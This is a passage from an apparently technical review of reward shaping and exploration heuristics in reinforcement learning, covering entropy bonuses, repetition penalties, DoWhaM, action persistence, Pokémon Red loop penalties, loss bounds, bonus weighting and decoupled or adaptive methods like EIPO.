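and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The bonus depends on these probabilities and not on what the agent has done. An agent that picks between two buttons by tossing a coin earns the full bonus even if it happens to press A five times running. An agent that presses seven buttons in a fixed order earns nothing if its policy leaves no choice to chance, although its use of the buttons is perfectly even.

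The randomness can free an agent from an unrewarded loop, but it also biases the agent towards states where precision doesn't matter. In the same paper's toy example, the agent first chooses between two states. In the good one, a tenth of the possible actions earn 1 and the rest lose 20. In the bad one, every action loses 1, so the agent loses no more by acting at random. With α = 1, the entropy bonus makes the bad state worth about −0.3 and the good one about −0.6. A learner chose the bad state with the bonus and the good state without it.

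*Decoding penalties* belong to language models, which write by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z and turning the scores into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the two usual kinds. The repetition penalty divides z by a factor θ, typically 1.1 to 1.3, if the token has already appeared and z is positive, and multiplies z by θ if z is negative. The frequency and presence penalties subtract from z instead:

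new z = z − α × (times the token has appeared) − β × (1 if it has appeared at all)

Repetition penalties applied while a model is writing change its scores but not its reward, so the model learns nothing from them, and its tendency to repeat itself returns once the user switches them off. By contrast, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.3 from the training reward when a model's reasoning loops without reaching the right answer, so the model can learn to avoid such loops.

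Decoding penalties still have some of the same faults as penalties on actions. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) points out that the strength of the division rule depends on where zero lies on the score scale, which training does not determine. With θ = 1.25, a score of 10 drops by 2. If every score were 8 lower, the probabilities before the penalty would be the same, but the drop would be only 0.4. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) warns that such rules suppress legitimate repeats such as names and function words. It also reports that a model trained with a penalty on repeated tokens switched to rare words, which improved the measure but made the text disjointed.

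The closest parallel to an agent using a game controller is a model that writes in bytes, with a vocabulary of only 256 symbols. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that frequency and presence penalties had no effect on the model's loops, because every common byte appears within a few steps and the penalties then lower the scores of all of them together. An agent with seven buttons would soon have the same problem under any rule based only on whether it has used a button before. The suggested remedy is to detect repeated sequences, as a pattern penalty does. Banning repeated bytes outright would have wrongly intervened on 41% of steps in normal text.

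### Rewarding actions that rarely work

Instead of penalising common actions, a designer can reward rare ones. A plain rarity bonus would encourage the agent to try every useless button. Seurin, Strub and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter*, avoid this by rewarding an action only when it changes something. For each action, their method, DoWhaM, counts U, the number of times the agent has used it in all of training, and E, the number of times it changed the state. The basic bonus is

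B = (η^(1 − E/U) − 1) / (η − 1)

where η is a setting that controls how strongly the bonus favours rarely effective actions. With η = 100, a "move" action that works 90% of the time has a bonus of about 0.006, while a "pick up" action that works 2% of the time has one of 0.91. The agent receives nothing if the action changes nothing. Otherwise it receives B/√N, where N is the number of times it has been in the resulting state during the episode.

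The division by √N is meant to stop the agent from endlessly picking up and dropping the same key. It discourages this loop but doesn't eliminate it, since the hundredth visit to a state still earns a tenth of the reward for the first. The loop also becomes less rewarding over training, because successful pick-ups raise E/U and so lower B.

Seurin and colleagues tested DoWhaM in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors, keys and boxes, using five runs per task. It needed between a tenth and a half as much experience as earlier methods, and it solved the hardest maze. In another test without any task reward, the DoWhaM agent still fetched the key, opened the locked room and picked up the ball in 7% of episodes, compared with less than 0.6% for three other novelty methods.

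The bonus could in principle trap an agent in a room full of objects, and all the agents did worse as the researchers added balls to the rooms. Still, only the DoWhaM agent consistently reached the exit in the version with the most balls. A noisy television remains a problem because its picture changes after every action, which makes useless actions look effective.

### When repetition helps

In many tasks, varied actions lead to less varied experience, contrary to the assumption behind penalising repetition. ε-greedy exploration picks each random action separately, so the agent stays close to its usual path. An agent that moves forward or backward at random in a long corridor has about one chance in a million of taking its next 20 steps forward.

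*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) makes one change to ε-greedy exploration. When the agent explores, it picks a random action and repeats it for n steps, with the probability of each n proportional to 1/n². Most repeats are short, but a few are very long. The agent's next choice now has about a 1 in 64 chance of carrying it at least 20 steps forward.

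The change was tested on 57 Atari games with two learners, Rainbow and R2D2. In the table, a score of 1 is human level, and the shortfall is how far the agent falls below human scores on average.

| Learner and exploration method | Median score | Shortfall from human level |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, ε-greedy | 2.26 | 0.143 |
| Rainbow, pseudo-count bonus | 1.73 | 0.150 |
| Rainbow, repeated random actions | 2.30 | 0.130 |
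| R2D2, standard exploration | 16.44 | 0.102 |
| R2D2, RND bonus | 11.14 | 0.151 |
| R2D2, repeated random actions | 17.77 | 0.077 |

Repeating actions gave modest gains over ordinary random exploration, while both novelty bonuses lowered the median score. RND scored higher only on the mean (42.17, against 40.16 for repeated actions with R2D2). A streak penalty would have discouraged the repetition that produced these gains.

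Repetition helps when an action has much the same effect everywhere. Dabney and colleagues expect their method to do badly in mazes that keep changing direction and in grids full of mines, and they note that an agent may waste thousands of steps running into a wall. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found the fixed distribution of durations ineffective in complex tasks, especially those involving physical contact, and got better results by basing the duration on how novel the state was. In *Select before Act*, Nie, Fu and Gao (2025) trained a robot with a policy in which one part learns which motors should repeat their last command at each step, and another part chooses new commands for the rest. The robot learned faster than with earlier repetition methods and moved more smoothly.

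Robot designers often go further and penalise change. *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a humanoid whose action is a list of 29 numbers, with a reward term of

−0.1 × ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖²

which is zero when the robot repeats its last command exactly. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) explains the usual reasons: sudden changes can make the joints oscillate, destabilise the robot and waste energy. That design uses a positive reward which is highest when the command stays the same.

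This is consistent with the case against loops because the time scales differ. The humanoid chooses an action every 0.02 seconds, so repeating one five times means holding a command for only 0.1 seconds. A robot can also get stuck in a loop by alternating rapidly between actions, which a penalty on change discourages.

The squared difference between consecutive commands penalises a steady sweep of the arm as much as a tremor with steps of the same size. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore penalises the curvature of the command sequence. Commands of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 incur no penalty because they change at a constant rate, while 0, 0.1 and 0 incur one. This resembles a pattern penalty for continuous movement.

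### Loop penalties in Pokémon Red

In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) give the fullest account of action-repetition penalties in a game. They trained agents on three early parts of Pokémon Red: leaving the house, walking to the tall grass outside town, and winning the first battle. Their first agents paced between two tiles, pressed A or the menu buttons, or pressed nothing.

Their reward includes 1.0 for movement to a new tile, 0.5 for visiting a position for the first time, 0.2 times the distance moved, 20 for reaching tall grass and 50 for winning the battle. Against this they set several penalties, mostly between 0.02 and 0.2:

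- A visit penalty applies once the agent has been on the same tile more than three times in an episode, and grows after more than five.
- A pattern penalty applies when the last 20 actions contain a repetitive pattern, such as alternating A and B. The agent earns a small bonus for breaking out.
- A position-loop penalty applies when the agent keeps returning to within a small radius of a recent position.
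- A streak penalty of 0.1 applies after three presses of A or B in a row, or three steps in the same position, with an additional 0.2 beyond five.

The agent also earns a tiny reward when its last several actions include at least four different ones. Directions are exempt from the streak penalty, so the agent can walk straight ahead.

Mudireddy and Patibandla first used large penalties, which made episode returns highly negative, and training collapsed. They recovered by making the penalties about ten times smaller. They give no learning curves for the failed runs, but the failure is plausible. If an untrained agent incurred a penalty of 1 on half of 1,000 steps, it would lose 500 points, far more than the 20 it could earn for reaching tall grass. *RLVP* (2026) reports a more extreme case in another setting, where agents trained on a penalty with no reward for success ended with a success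 rate of zero in every run. It recommends letting the task reward drive learning and using penalties only for specific actions that a program can check.

### Can the agent profit from breaking patterns?

A bonus for breaking a pattern gives the agent a reason to start one. Suppose the pattern penalty costs p each time it applies and breaking out pays b. An agent that incurs the penalty n times and then breaks out gains

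b − np

per round, ignoring discounting. If one penalty is enough to qualify for the bonus, a new cycle pays for itself whenever b is greater than p. The penalty applies to "repeated detection", so the first detection may be free. In that case n can be zero, and any bonus at all would pay.

Mudireddy and Patibandla do not give the size of b. With b = 0.05, p = 0.02 and a round of 20 steps, the agent would gain 0.03 per round, or about 1.5 in total if it continued forever at their discount factor of 0.999. This is far less than the reward of 20 for reaching tall grass, so the bonus alone would attract only an agent that had not found a larger reward.

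The larger risk is the reward for distance, which gives 0.2 for every one-tile step, including steps back. Over the same 20 steps, a pacing agent receives 4 points before penalties. If the 1.0 reward for "movement to a new tile" also applies to tiles the agent has visited before, it receives 1.2 per step and keeps 0.6 even after three simultaneous penalties of 0.2. If that reward covers only unvisited tiles, one such penalty cancels the gain. An agent walking round a two-by-two square may also collect the reward for using four different actions, although the visit penalty soon applies.

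If b is no higher than the unavoidable penalty, the agent gains no net reward by breaking patterns. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach for an agent that uses software tools, with a rule against repeated and empty commands that can only subtract reward.

### What the Pokémon results show

The main result is a drop in "loop episodes" from 41.2% to 4.7%, based on 1,000 episodes before the change and 1,000 after. An episode counts as a loop if the agent visits one position more than ten times or the pattern detector triggers more than 20 times. The penalties act on the same quantities, so the result mainly confirms that the agent learned to avoid the penalties. An agent that spent 150 steps circling a ring of 20 tiles would visit each tile seven or eight times, and its episode could still count as normal.

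The mix of actions also changed:

| Share of actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 27.2% | 68.2% |
| A | 32.1% | 24.3% (A and B together) |
| No action | 28.4% | 7.5% |
| All other buttons | 12.3% | None left |

Mudireddy and Patibandla also removed the Start and Select buttons when they added the penalties, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalties' effect. If those two buttons had made up all of the remaining 12.3%, removing them while keeping the other actions in the same relative proportions would have raised movement only to 31.0%. Most of the shift therefore has another explanation, likely the penalties, though fewer trips into menus may also have made movement more useful.

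They also report that the entropy of the action mix rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits, which they describe as a gain of about 50% in exploration efficiency. The first figure is inconsistent with the shares reported before the change. Those shares would give at least 1.92 bits, more than the figure reported afterwards, even if all movement had been in one direction and all the other presses had been of one button. A more even mix of buttons would also not prove better exploration, since the quickest way across a field is to keep pressing one direction.

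The evidence is better for the *visited mask*, an extra image that marks the tiles the agent has already visited on the current map. Two versions of the agent, one with the mask and one without, each trained for 300,000 steps on the walk to the tall grass.

| Measure per episode | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Different positions visited | 34.2 | 48.1 |
| Steps per different position | 4.8 | 3.1 |
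| Share of the town's tiles visited | 12% | 41% |

The mask supplies part of the history that the visit penalty depends on, so an improvement makes sense. But it does not show how many times the agent has visited a tile, and the network's only other input is the last four frames, so the network cannot distinguish a third visit from a sixth. The size of the benefit is uncertain because coverage of the town more than tripled while the number of positions rose by only 41%, which is possible only if the two measures cover different areas or one of them is wrong.

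None of these comparisons shows whether the penalties helped the agents complete their tasks. The final agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60% and won about half their battles, but there are no matching figures for agents trained without the penalties. In this game, advancing a conversation or choosing an attack often takes several presses of A, which the streak penalty discourages. Mudireddy and Patibandla mention that a person may have to step in during dialogue when they test the agent, but they do not say why. A test with the streak penalty switched off during conversations would show whether the penalty is the cause.

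## What the heuristics cost in optimality and stability

Penalizing an agent for pressing A repeatedly can make it worse at a game that needs repeated presses. The task reward it can lose this way is limited if it learns the best policy for the reward it receives, but bonuses and penalties can also prevent it from learning that policy.

### A limit on the lost reward

Let J_R(π) be the expected return that a policy π earns from the task reward R, and J_F(π) the expected return it earns from the shaping reward F. Let π* be the best policy for R alone, and π̂ the best policy for R + F. Under the combined reward, π̂ does at least as well as π*:

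J_R(π̂) + J_F(π̂) ≥ J_R(π*) + J_F(π*)

Rearranging gives

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ J_F(π̂) − J_F(π*)

The left-hand side is the task reward that the agent loses because of the shaping. It cannot exceed the difference between the two policies' shaping returns. If every penalty lies between −c and 0, then J_F(π̂) is at most 0 and J_F(π*) is at least −c(1 + γ + γ² + …). Therefore

lost task reward ≤ c / (1 − γ)

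The same limit holds for bonuses between 0 and c. It also holds for history-dependent rewards, as long as both policies can use the history.

With γ = 0.99 the limit is 100c, so a penalty of 0.1 could reduce the agent's return by up to 10. For example, suppose a robot earns 0.1 for every step on which it holds a tray level, for a discounted return of 10 if it never stops. It can also put the tray down, which ends the episode with no reward. Holding the tray keeps the robot in a state it has already seen, so a revisit penalty just above 0.1 makes the net reward for every step negative. The best policy is then to put the tray down at once, which gives up the full return of 10.

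For most tasks the limit greatly overstates the loss. With a penalty, J_F(π̂) cannot be positive, so the loss is never more than the total penalty that the best policy for the task would incur. The direct walk along the corridor never revisits a position, so a revisit penalty of any size causes no loss there. This argument does not apply to bonuses, because the loss depends on how much novelty other policies can collect by taking detours. Ending episodes after 50 steps also lowers the limit, from 100c to 39.5c.

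### A door that opens on the eighth press

Suppose a room contains a button, a door and a side exit. The door opens on the eighth press of the button and gives a reward of 10. A hidden counter tracks the presses, so the agent sees no change during the first seven. The side exit is one step away and gives a reward of 8. Either reward ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, pressing the button eight times gives a discounted return of 10 × 0.99⁷ ≈ 9.32, so the door is the better choice.

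Each of the first seven presses leaves the agent in a state it has already seen. A revisit penalty of c therefore lowers the return from the door by

c(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁶) = 6.79c

The door remains the better choice only if c is below about 0.19. In the corridor with the one-sided bonus, however, finishing was better than the loop at the start only when the penalty exceeded 0.36, and better than the best loop only when it exceeded 0.39.

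| Penalty c | Return from the door | Return from the side exit | Best policy in the room | Best policy in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.32 | 8 | Open the door | Loop |
| 0.1 | 8.64 | 8 | Open the door | Loop |
| 0.3 | 7.28 | 8 | Take the side exit | Loop |
| 0.4 | 6.60 | 8 | Take the side exit | Finish |

No single penalty gives the right behaviour in both places, and values between 0.19 and 0.39 give the wrong behaviour in both. With c = 0.4, the door would have to be worth more than about 11.50 for the agent to keep pressing. A better solution is to display the number of presses, so that every press leads to a new state. The penalty would then never apply to pressing, and the designer could make it large enough for the corridor.

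Lidayan and colleagues use an identity that breaks an agent's total loss into the value it gives up at each step by not choosing the best action. In the room, the agent gives up nothing until the penalty c passes 0.19. It then gives up 1.32 on its first step, and raising c further does not increase the loss. For c = 0.2, the general limit is 20, while the total penalty on the eight presses is 1.36, close to the true loss of 1.32.

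Dupty and colleagues penalised each duplicate observation by 1/40 of the reward for success. Ignoring discounting, an agent certain to succeed breaks even at 40 extra repeats, beyond which it does better to fail without repeating itself. The break-even point falls in proportion to the chance of success, so an agent with a one in four chance should accept only 10 extra repeats. This matters little in ALFWorld, where episodes last at most 50 steps and the agent cannot give up early. It would matter more for an agent that has to check a slow job many times.

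### Letting the heuristic fade

Reducing the weight of the bonus or penalty during training can avoid a permanent loss. A lifelong novelty bonus shrinks on its own as states become familiar, but an episodic bonus or revisit penalty has to be reduced on a schedule. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the bonus a weight that can decay over time, and warns that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the optimum. As the weight approaches zero, so does the limit c/(1 − γ).

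Like a lifelong bonus, a penalty that fades to zero cannot permanently prevent a rewarded loop. Suppose the designer starts with a penalty of 0.4 and reduces it steadily to zero. In the room, opening the door becomes the best policy about halfway through the schedule, when the penalty drops below 0.19. In the corridor, looping becomes the best policy again after 3% of the schedule.

Fading the penalty works better for unrewarded loops. In the corridor without the one-sided bonus, the penalty only has to last until the agent has found the goal and learned its value. If it fades before then, the agent may fall back into the loop.

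The agent may also fail to discover that the best policy has changed. By the time the door becomes the better choice, the agent in the room has learned to take the side exit. If it chooses at random between pressing and leaving on 10% of its steps, and otherwise leaves, its chance of pressing eight times in a row is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. So although the fading has made the right policy optimal again, the agent will almost certainly never find it.

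Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tested reducing the weight on the RND novelty bonus linearly during training on 61 Atari games. This worked better than keeping the weight constant, but the right schedule varied between games. In Carnival, their own method for adjusting the weight gave the bonus more influence near the end of training, and the score jumped at the same time.

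### A penalty that should be harmless

Bahrpeyma distinguishes "objective safety", whether shaping preserves the intended optimum, from "optimisation stability", whether the agent can still learn reliably. A reward can preserve the intended optimum and still make learning very unreliable.

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to cross a grid by an invisible path. A step off the path sent the agent back, but the path stayed the same for the rest of the episode, so an agent with a memory could learn from its mistakes. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and episodes lasted at most 128 steps. The researchers tested five networks with memory and one without, running each version ten times for 20 million steps.

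They then added a penalty of 1/128 for every step off the path. They say this leaves the optimal policy unchanged because falls are avoidable. That is strictly true only for an agent that has already learned the path, but finishing is still clearly worthwhile for one that has to search. The penalties for twenty falls would total about 0.16, while reaching the goal on the last permitted step is worth 0.53 at their discount factor of 0.995. Yet success fell to zero with all six networks. For most of training, the typical agent never fell and spent all 128 steps moving about on tiles it had learned were safe. Large penalties had made training collapse in Pokémon Red, but here a penalty of less than 1% of the reward for reaching the goal was enough to create an unrewarded loop.

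A tiny reward for repetition had much the same effect in another version, where agents earned 0.1/128 each time they re-entered a known tile. By the formula c/(1 − γ), an agent could never collect more than 0.16 this way, so finishing was still the best policy. Yet the networks with memory succeeded in only 2% to 7% of test episodes. Early in training, most agents were probably rewarded only for re-entering known tiles, and they learned to keep doing it.

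The table shows success rates for a standard memory network (GRU), a newer one (GatedDeltaNet) and the network without memory. E3B is the novelty bonus that compares each state with earlier ones in the same episode.

| Task reward | GRU | GRU + E3B | GatedDeltaNet | GatedDeltaNet + E3B | No memory | No memory + E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal only | 14% | 18% | 17% | 63% | 6% | 0% |
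| With penalty for leaving the path | 0% | 17% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| With reward for re-entering known tiles | 3% | 18% | 2% | 62% | 1% | 0% |
| With reward for progress along the path | 31% | 18% | 67% | 65% | 5% | 1% |

The novelty bonus undid the damage from the penalty in networks that could remember the path, and it did not have to be larger than the penalty to do so. The E3B bonus averaged about 2.6 times the penalty per step. Another bonus, NovelD, which is given only on the first visit to a state in an episode, averaged 0.3 times the penalty. GatedDeltaNet succeeded about equally often with either. The agents apparently needed only a small incentive to start exploring again.

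The last row shows that a bonus can do harm when the task reward already guides the agent well. E3B reduced the success rates of four of the five memory networks in that version. NovelD did less harm and raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate to 82%.

The effect of a penalty also depends on whether the agent has somewhere to avoid it. In a second task, the agent had to remember an object and choose the matching branch at a junction. A small penalty for moving caused no collapse in this task, which Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute to the lack of a comparable place where the agent could stay without being penalised.

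### Chasing a shrinking bonus

A lifelong bonus makes learning harder because it changes while the agent is estimating it. For example, an action might earn only the count bonus 1/√n on its nth use. The agent's estimate starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards each new bonus.

| Use of the action | Bonus received | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 4th | 0.50 | 0.23 |
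| 11th | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 25th | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The estimate is too low while the action is new and too high once it is familiar. If another action gave a steady reward of 0.22, the agent would still prefer the old one after 25 uses, although the old one now gives less. A higher learning rate would shorten the lag but make the estimates more sensitive to chance. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) describes the same two problems with novelty bonuses, that a moving target requires more data and that old bonuses persist in the agent's estimates. Longer routes add to the delay because a drop in the bonus has to propagate back through the estimates for all the earlier steps.

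Replay memory makes the problem worse. Many learners store past steps with their rewards and train on them again later. After 100 visits to a state, the average count bonus in the memory is 0.19, but the latest visit earned 0.10. A learner that samples the memory evenly therefore trains on bonuses that average almost twice the current one.

The program could recalculate each bonus when it retrieves the step, but then the value the agent is trying to learn changes with every recalculation. Clearing the memory whenever the shaping reward changes avoids mixing old and new bonuses but discards experience. Bahrpeyma discusses these trade-offs for shaping rewards based on a changing potential, and found no controlled study that isolates which matters most. Algorithms that train only on fresh experience, such as PPO, avoid stale rewards, but the value they are trying to learn still changes during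 training.

Revisit penalties of a fixed size do not go stale in this way, because a stored penalty stays correct for the history in which it occurred. But the program cannot recalculate the penalty from the state alone, so it has to store either the penalty or enough of the episode's history to recalculate it.

### The size of the bonus

The weight of a bonus matters most when the task reward is rare. Until the agent finds the goal, the bonus is the only reward it receives, however small, but after that the bonus competes with the task reward.

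In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) tested weights for the novelty bonus from 0.01 to 100 on two small tasks. In DeepSea, the agent moves down one row of a grid at each step and chooses left or right. Only the bottom right-hand corner gives a substantial reward, and on a 10 by 10 grid random choices lead there about once in a thousand attempts. In Hallway, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal cell and another 1 for every 10 steps it stays there. It loses 0.01 each time it moves right or stays still. They used a version with 10 empty cells beyond the goal, so the search for novelty could draw the agent away from it.

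In DeepSea, ordinary agents with a novelty bonus were sensitive to its weight, especially when it was large. In Hallway, agents learned little with very large or very small weights. A rough calculation shows why large weights fail in Hallway. Staying at the goal earns 0.09 per step on average. A count bonus with a weight of 1 falls below that after about 120 visits to a cell, but one with a weight of 100 takes more than 1.2 million visits. Training in that version lasts only two million steps, spread over 21 cells, so the bonus stays large enough to distract the agent throughout training.

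Schäfer and colleagues also varied how quickly the bonus faded and again found strong effects, particularly in Hallway. For the count bonus, they added between 0.01 and 100 to the counter on each visit. If the counter starts at zero, adding k each time changes the bonus from 1/√n to 1/√(kn). This only multiplies every bonus by 1/√k, so the test would measure sensitivity to scale a second time. For bonuses based on prediction error, they varied the predictor's learning rate, which does change how quickly the bonus fades.

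A bonus weight tuned for one game does not reliably work for others. Chen and colleagues tried several weights for RND on selected Atari games, and none was consistently better than the rest. They also could not predict the best weight from how hard a game was to explore. James Bond, for example, is considered easy to explore, yet a large bonus worked better there than a small one.

### What normalisation does to the weight

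Programs often normalise rewards during training to keep them in a convenient range. If a program normalises the sum of the task reward and the bonus, a large bonus early in training also shrinks the task reward. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the two separately and, where appropriate, normalising them separately. Chen and colleagues found that normalising the task reward as well as the bonus improved on the original RND, especially in games where RND had done worse than no bonus.

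Separate normalisation is risky because it can stop a bonus from fading. Suppose all the raw bonuses have shrunk to a hundredth of their original size. Their recent standard deviation has shrunk by the same factor, so dividing by it makes the normalised bonuses as large as they were at the start. The agent then keeps receiving large rewards for differences in novelty that hardly matter any more.

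Subtracting the average reward can cause a different problem. If a revisit penalty of 0.4 applies on three quarters of steps, the average is −0.3. Subtracting this leaves a reward of −0.1 for a revisit and 0.3 for a new state. The relative preference for new states is the same, but every step now brings an extra 0.3, which encourages the agent to prolong the episode. In the corridor, adding a constant of this kind turned a penalty that made finishing optimal into a bonus that made looping optimal.

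### When the agent cannot see the history

An agent that sees only its current state can at best learn the average of a history-dependent reward, and this distorts its choices. Suppose it enters a position five times in an episode and receives a penalty of 0.25 for each revisit. The average penalty per entry is 0.20, so the agent becomes too reluctant to enter the position for the first time and slightly too willing to return. The average also changes as the policy improves, because it depends on how often the agent revisits the position.

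Creus Castanyer and colleagues helped agents in a fixed maze by showing them their visit counts. They also tested the idea on Procgen-Maze, where each episode has a new maze that looks different. Exact counts are impractical there, so they used E3B and showed the agent the matrix that E3B uses to summarise the episode so far. Only the agent with this extra input reached the goals consistently.

The results on the invisible path seem consistent with this, since E3B reduced the memoryless agent's success rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. But that agent could remember neither which states had already earned a bonus nor the path itself, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two limitations. The bonus did not appear to improve what the networks with memory remembered. GatedDeltaNet's success rate rose from 17% to 63%, while the researchers' ability to read the path from its memory barely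 changed. The bonus probably helped by exposing the agent to more of the path. That comparison used only two runs per version, so it is suggestive at best.

### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

Another approach is to leave the bonus out of the reward for the policy that will do the task. In *decoupled reinforcement learning*, Schäfer and colleagues train two policies at once. An exploration policy acts in the environment and learns from the task reward plus the bonus. An exploitation policy learns from the same experience but receives only the task reward, so the bonus cannot change which behaviour is optimal for it. The designer keeps the exploitation policy after training.

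Decoupling made the choice of weight less critical. In DeepSea, two of the three decoupled versions came close to the best possible score at almost every weight from 0.01 to 100. In Hallway, the benefit was small, and all the methods still needed careful tuning.

The difficulty is that the exploitation policy learns from actions that another policy chose. One of the standard corrections multiplies each learning update by

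weight = (probability of the action under the exploitation policy) / (probability under the exploration policy)

If the exploitation policy takes an action 90% of the time and the exploration policy takes it 1% of the time, the weight is 90, and a single step can cause a very large update. Schäfer and colleagues observed that unstable weights coincided with some of the drops in performance. Penalising differences between the two policies made the results more consistent, but it also reduced the separation that motivated the method.

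The next table compares the usual approach with decoupling and with showing the agent its visit counts. The Hallway columns give the distance to the goal, and in both versions the corridor continues just as far beyond it. A2C and DQN are two standard learning algorithms. Schäfer and colleagues averaged their scores over all of training, so a low score may reflect slow learning, a poor final policy, or both.

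| Method, all with a count bonus | DeepSea 10 | DeepSea 20 | DeepSea 30 | Hallway 10 | Hallway 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, one policy | 0.98 | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| A2C, decoupled | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| DQN, decoupled | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| A2C, shown the counts | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.04 | not run | not run |
| DQN, shown the counts | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.42 | not run | not run |
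| Best possible | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.80 | 2.60 |

No method is best in every case. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that showing the agent the counts beats decoupling on the harder DeepSea grids, but this holds mainly for DQN. With A2C, decoupling did better on the 20 by 20 grid.

Schäfer and colleagues observed another loop in Hallway, where most of the ordinary agents and some of the decoupled ones reached the goal and then stepped back and forth between it and the cell to its left. In the shorter Hallway, an agent that does this scores 1 for arriving, loses 0.10 on the way and loses another 0.05 while shuttling. The total is 0.85, exactly the average for A2C with one policy. In the longer version the same behaviour scores 0.70, exactly the average for decoupled A2C. The shuttling earns no reward, and staying still at the goal would have earned far more. The loop probably persists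 because each step of waiting is penalised 0.01 and the reward comes only after ten of them, so agents rarely discover that waiting pays off.

Decoupling also cannot prevent a loop that the task reward makes worthwhile. If the corridor's one-sided bonus were part of the task reward, the exploitation policy would learn to loop, even if a revisit penalty had taught the exploration policy to finish.

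### Adjusting the weight automatically

Chen and colleagues also train two policies, but use the comparison between them to set the weight. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), requires the policy that receives the bonus to earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task reward alone. Nobody knows in advance how much that is, so EIPO uses a second policy, trained only on the task reward, as a stand-in. The policy with the bonus learns from

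(1 + α)R + bonus

where α is a number that the method adjusts during training. If the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than its partner, α rises and the task counts for more. If it earns more, α falls and the bonus regains influence. The two policies take turns at gathering experience, and each turn lasts until the objective stops improving.

The earlier limit on the return lost to a bonus of at most c is now c/((1 + α)(1 − γ)). Raising α from 0 to 9 cuts this limit to a tenth.

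Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO in a small world where randomly placed dots kept a lower corridor looking new, while the reward was at the top. An agent trained with plain RND was drawn to the dots and did worse than one with no bonus. EIPO reduced α at first, then raised it once the agent had found the reward, and did better than both.

They then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They measured the probability of improvement, which is above 0.5 if one method tends to score higher than another. It was 0.49 for RND against no bonus, so adding the bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help. It was 0.65 for EIPO against no bonus, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.67, and 0.59 for EIPO against the version of RND whose bonus weight fell on a fixed schedule.

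The advantage was less clear on the games where exploration is hardest. On the games where RND beat PPO without a bonus, the average score relative to that baseline was 436 for EIPO, 427 for RND with normalised task rewards and 384 for the version with a fixed schedule. The intervals for all three were very wide, starting at about 110 or lower and ending above 750. A decoupled method that only kept its two policies similar scored 1.5, so it lost almost all the benefit of the bonus. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when the ICM curiosity bonus replaced RND.

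EIPO's guarantee depends on how closely its stand-in matches the best policy. In the room with the hidden counter, suppose neither policy has ever pressed the button eight times. Both take the side exit and earn the same task reward, so the comparison leaves α unchanged and the agent never learns about the door.

In *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) train a small network to set the bonus's weight in each state so that the weighted bonus correlates with the task reward that follows. The bonus therefore grows in states from which the agent tends to succeed and shrinks elsewhere. In MiniGrid tasks with rare rewards, they report faster and more stable learning than with a fixed weight.

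The method can learn little until the agent has earned some task reward. If every return is zero, there is no correlation to learn from, and a second term in the training objective pulls all the weights towards a preset value, so the method behaves much like a fixed weight. The method also rescales the curiosity bonus within each batch of experience and gives a bonus only for steps that are more surprising than the batch's average. Some steps will nearly always be above average, however familiar the environment has become, so the bonus no longer fades on its own. The network can lower the weights but cannot set them to zero, so the agent always has an incentive to explore.

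## Novelty bonuses rewritten to leave the optimal policy unchanged

Tuning the weight of a novelty bonus limits the harm it can do, but the agent may still get more reward from seeking novelty than from doing the task. A more ambitious approach is to rewrite the bonus so that the best policy for the task stays the best once the bonus is added. Conservative shaping has this property, and several methods are designed to extend it to novelty bonuses.

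### Repaying the bonus at the end of the episode

The simplest method is *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), which Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program takes them all back. If the episode has N steps, numbered from 0, and Fₜ is the bonus at step t, the shaping reward is

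Fₜ on every step except the last

−(F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …) / γᴺ⁻¹ on the last step

where the sum covers all the earlier steps. Discounting multiplies the last reward by γᴺ⁻¹, which cancels the division, so the shaping rewards add up to zero whatever the agent does.

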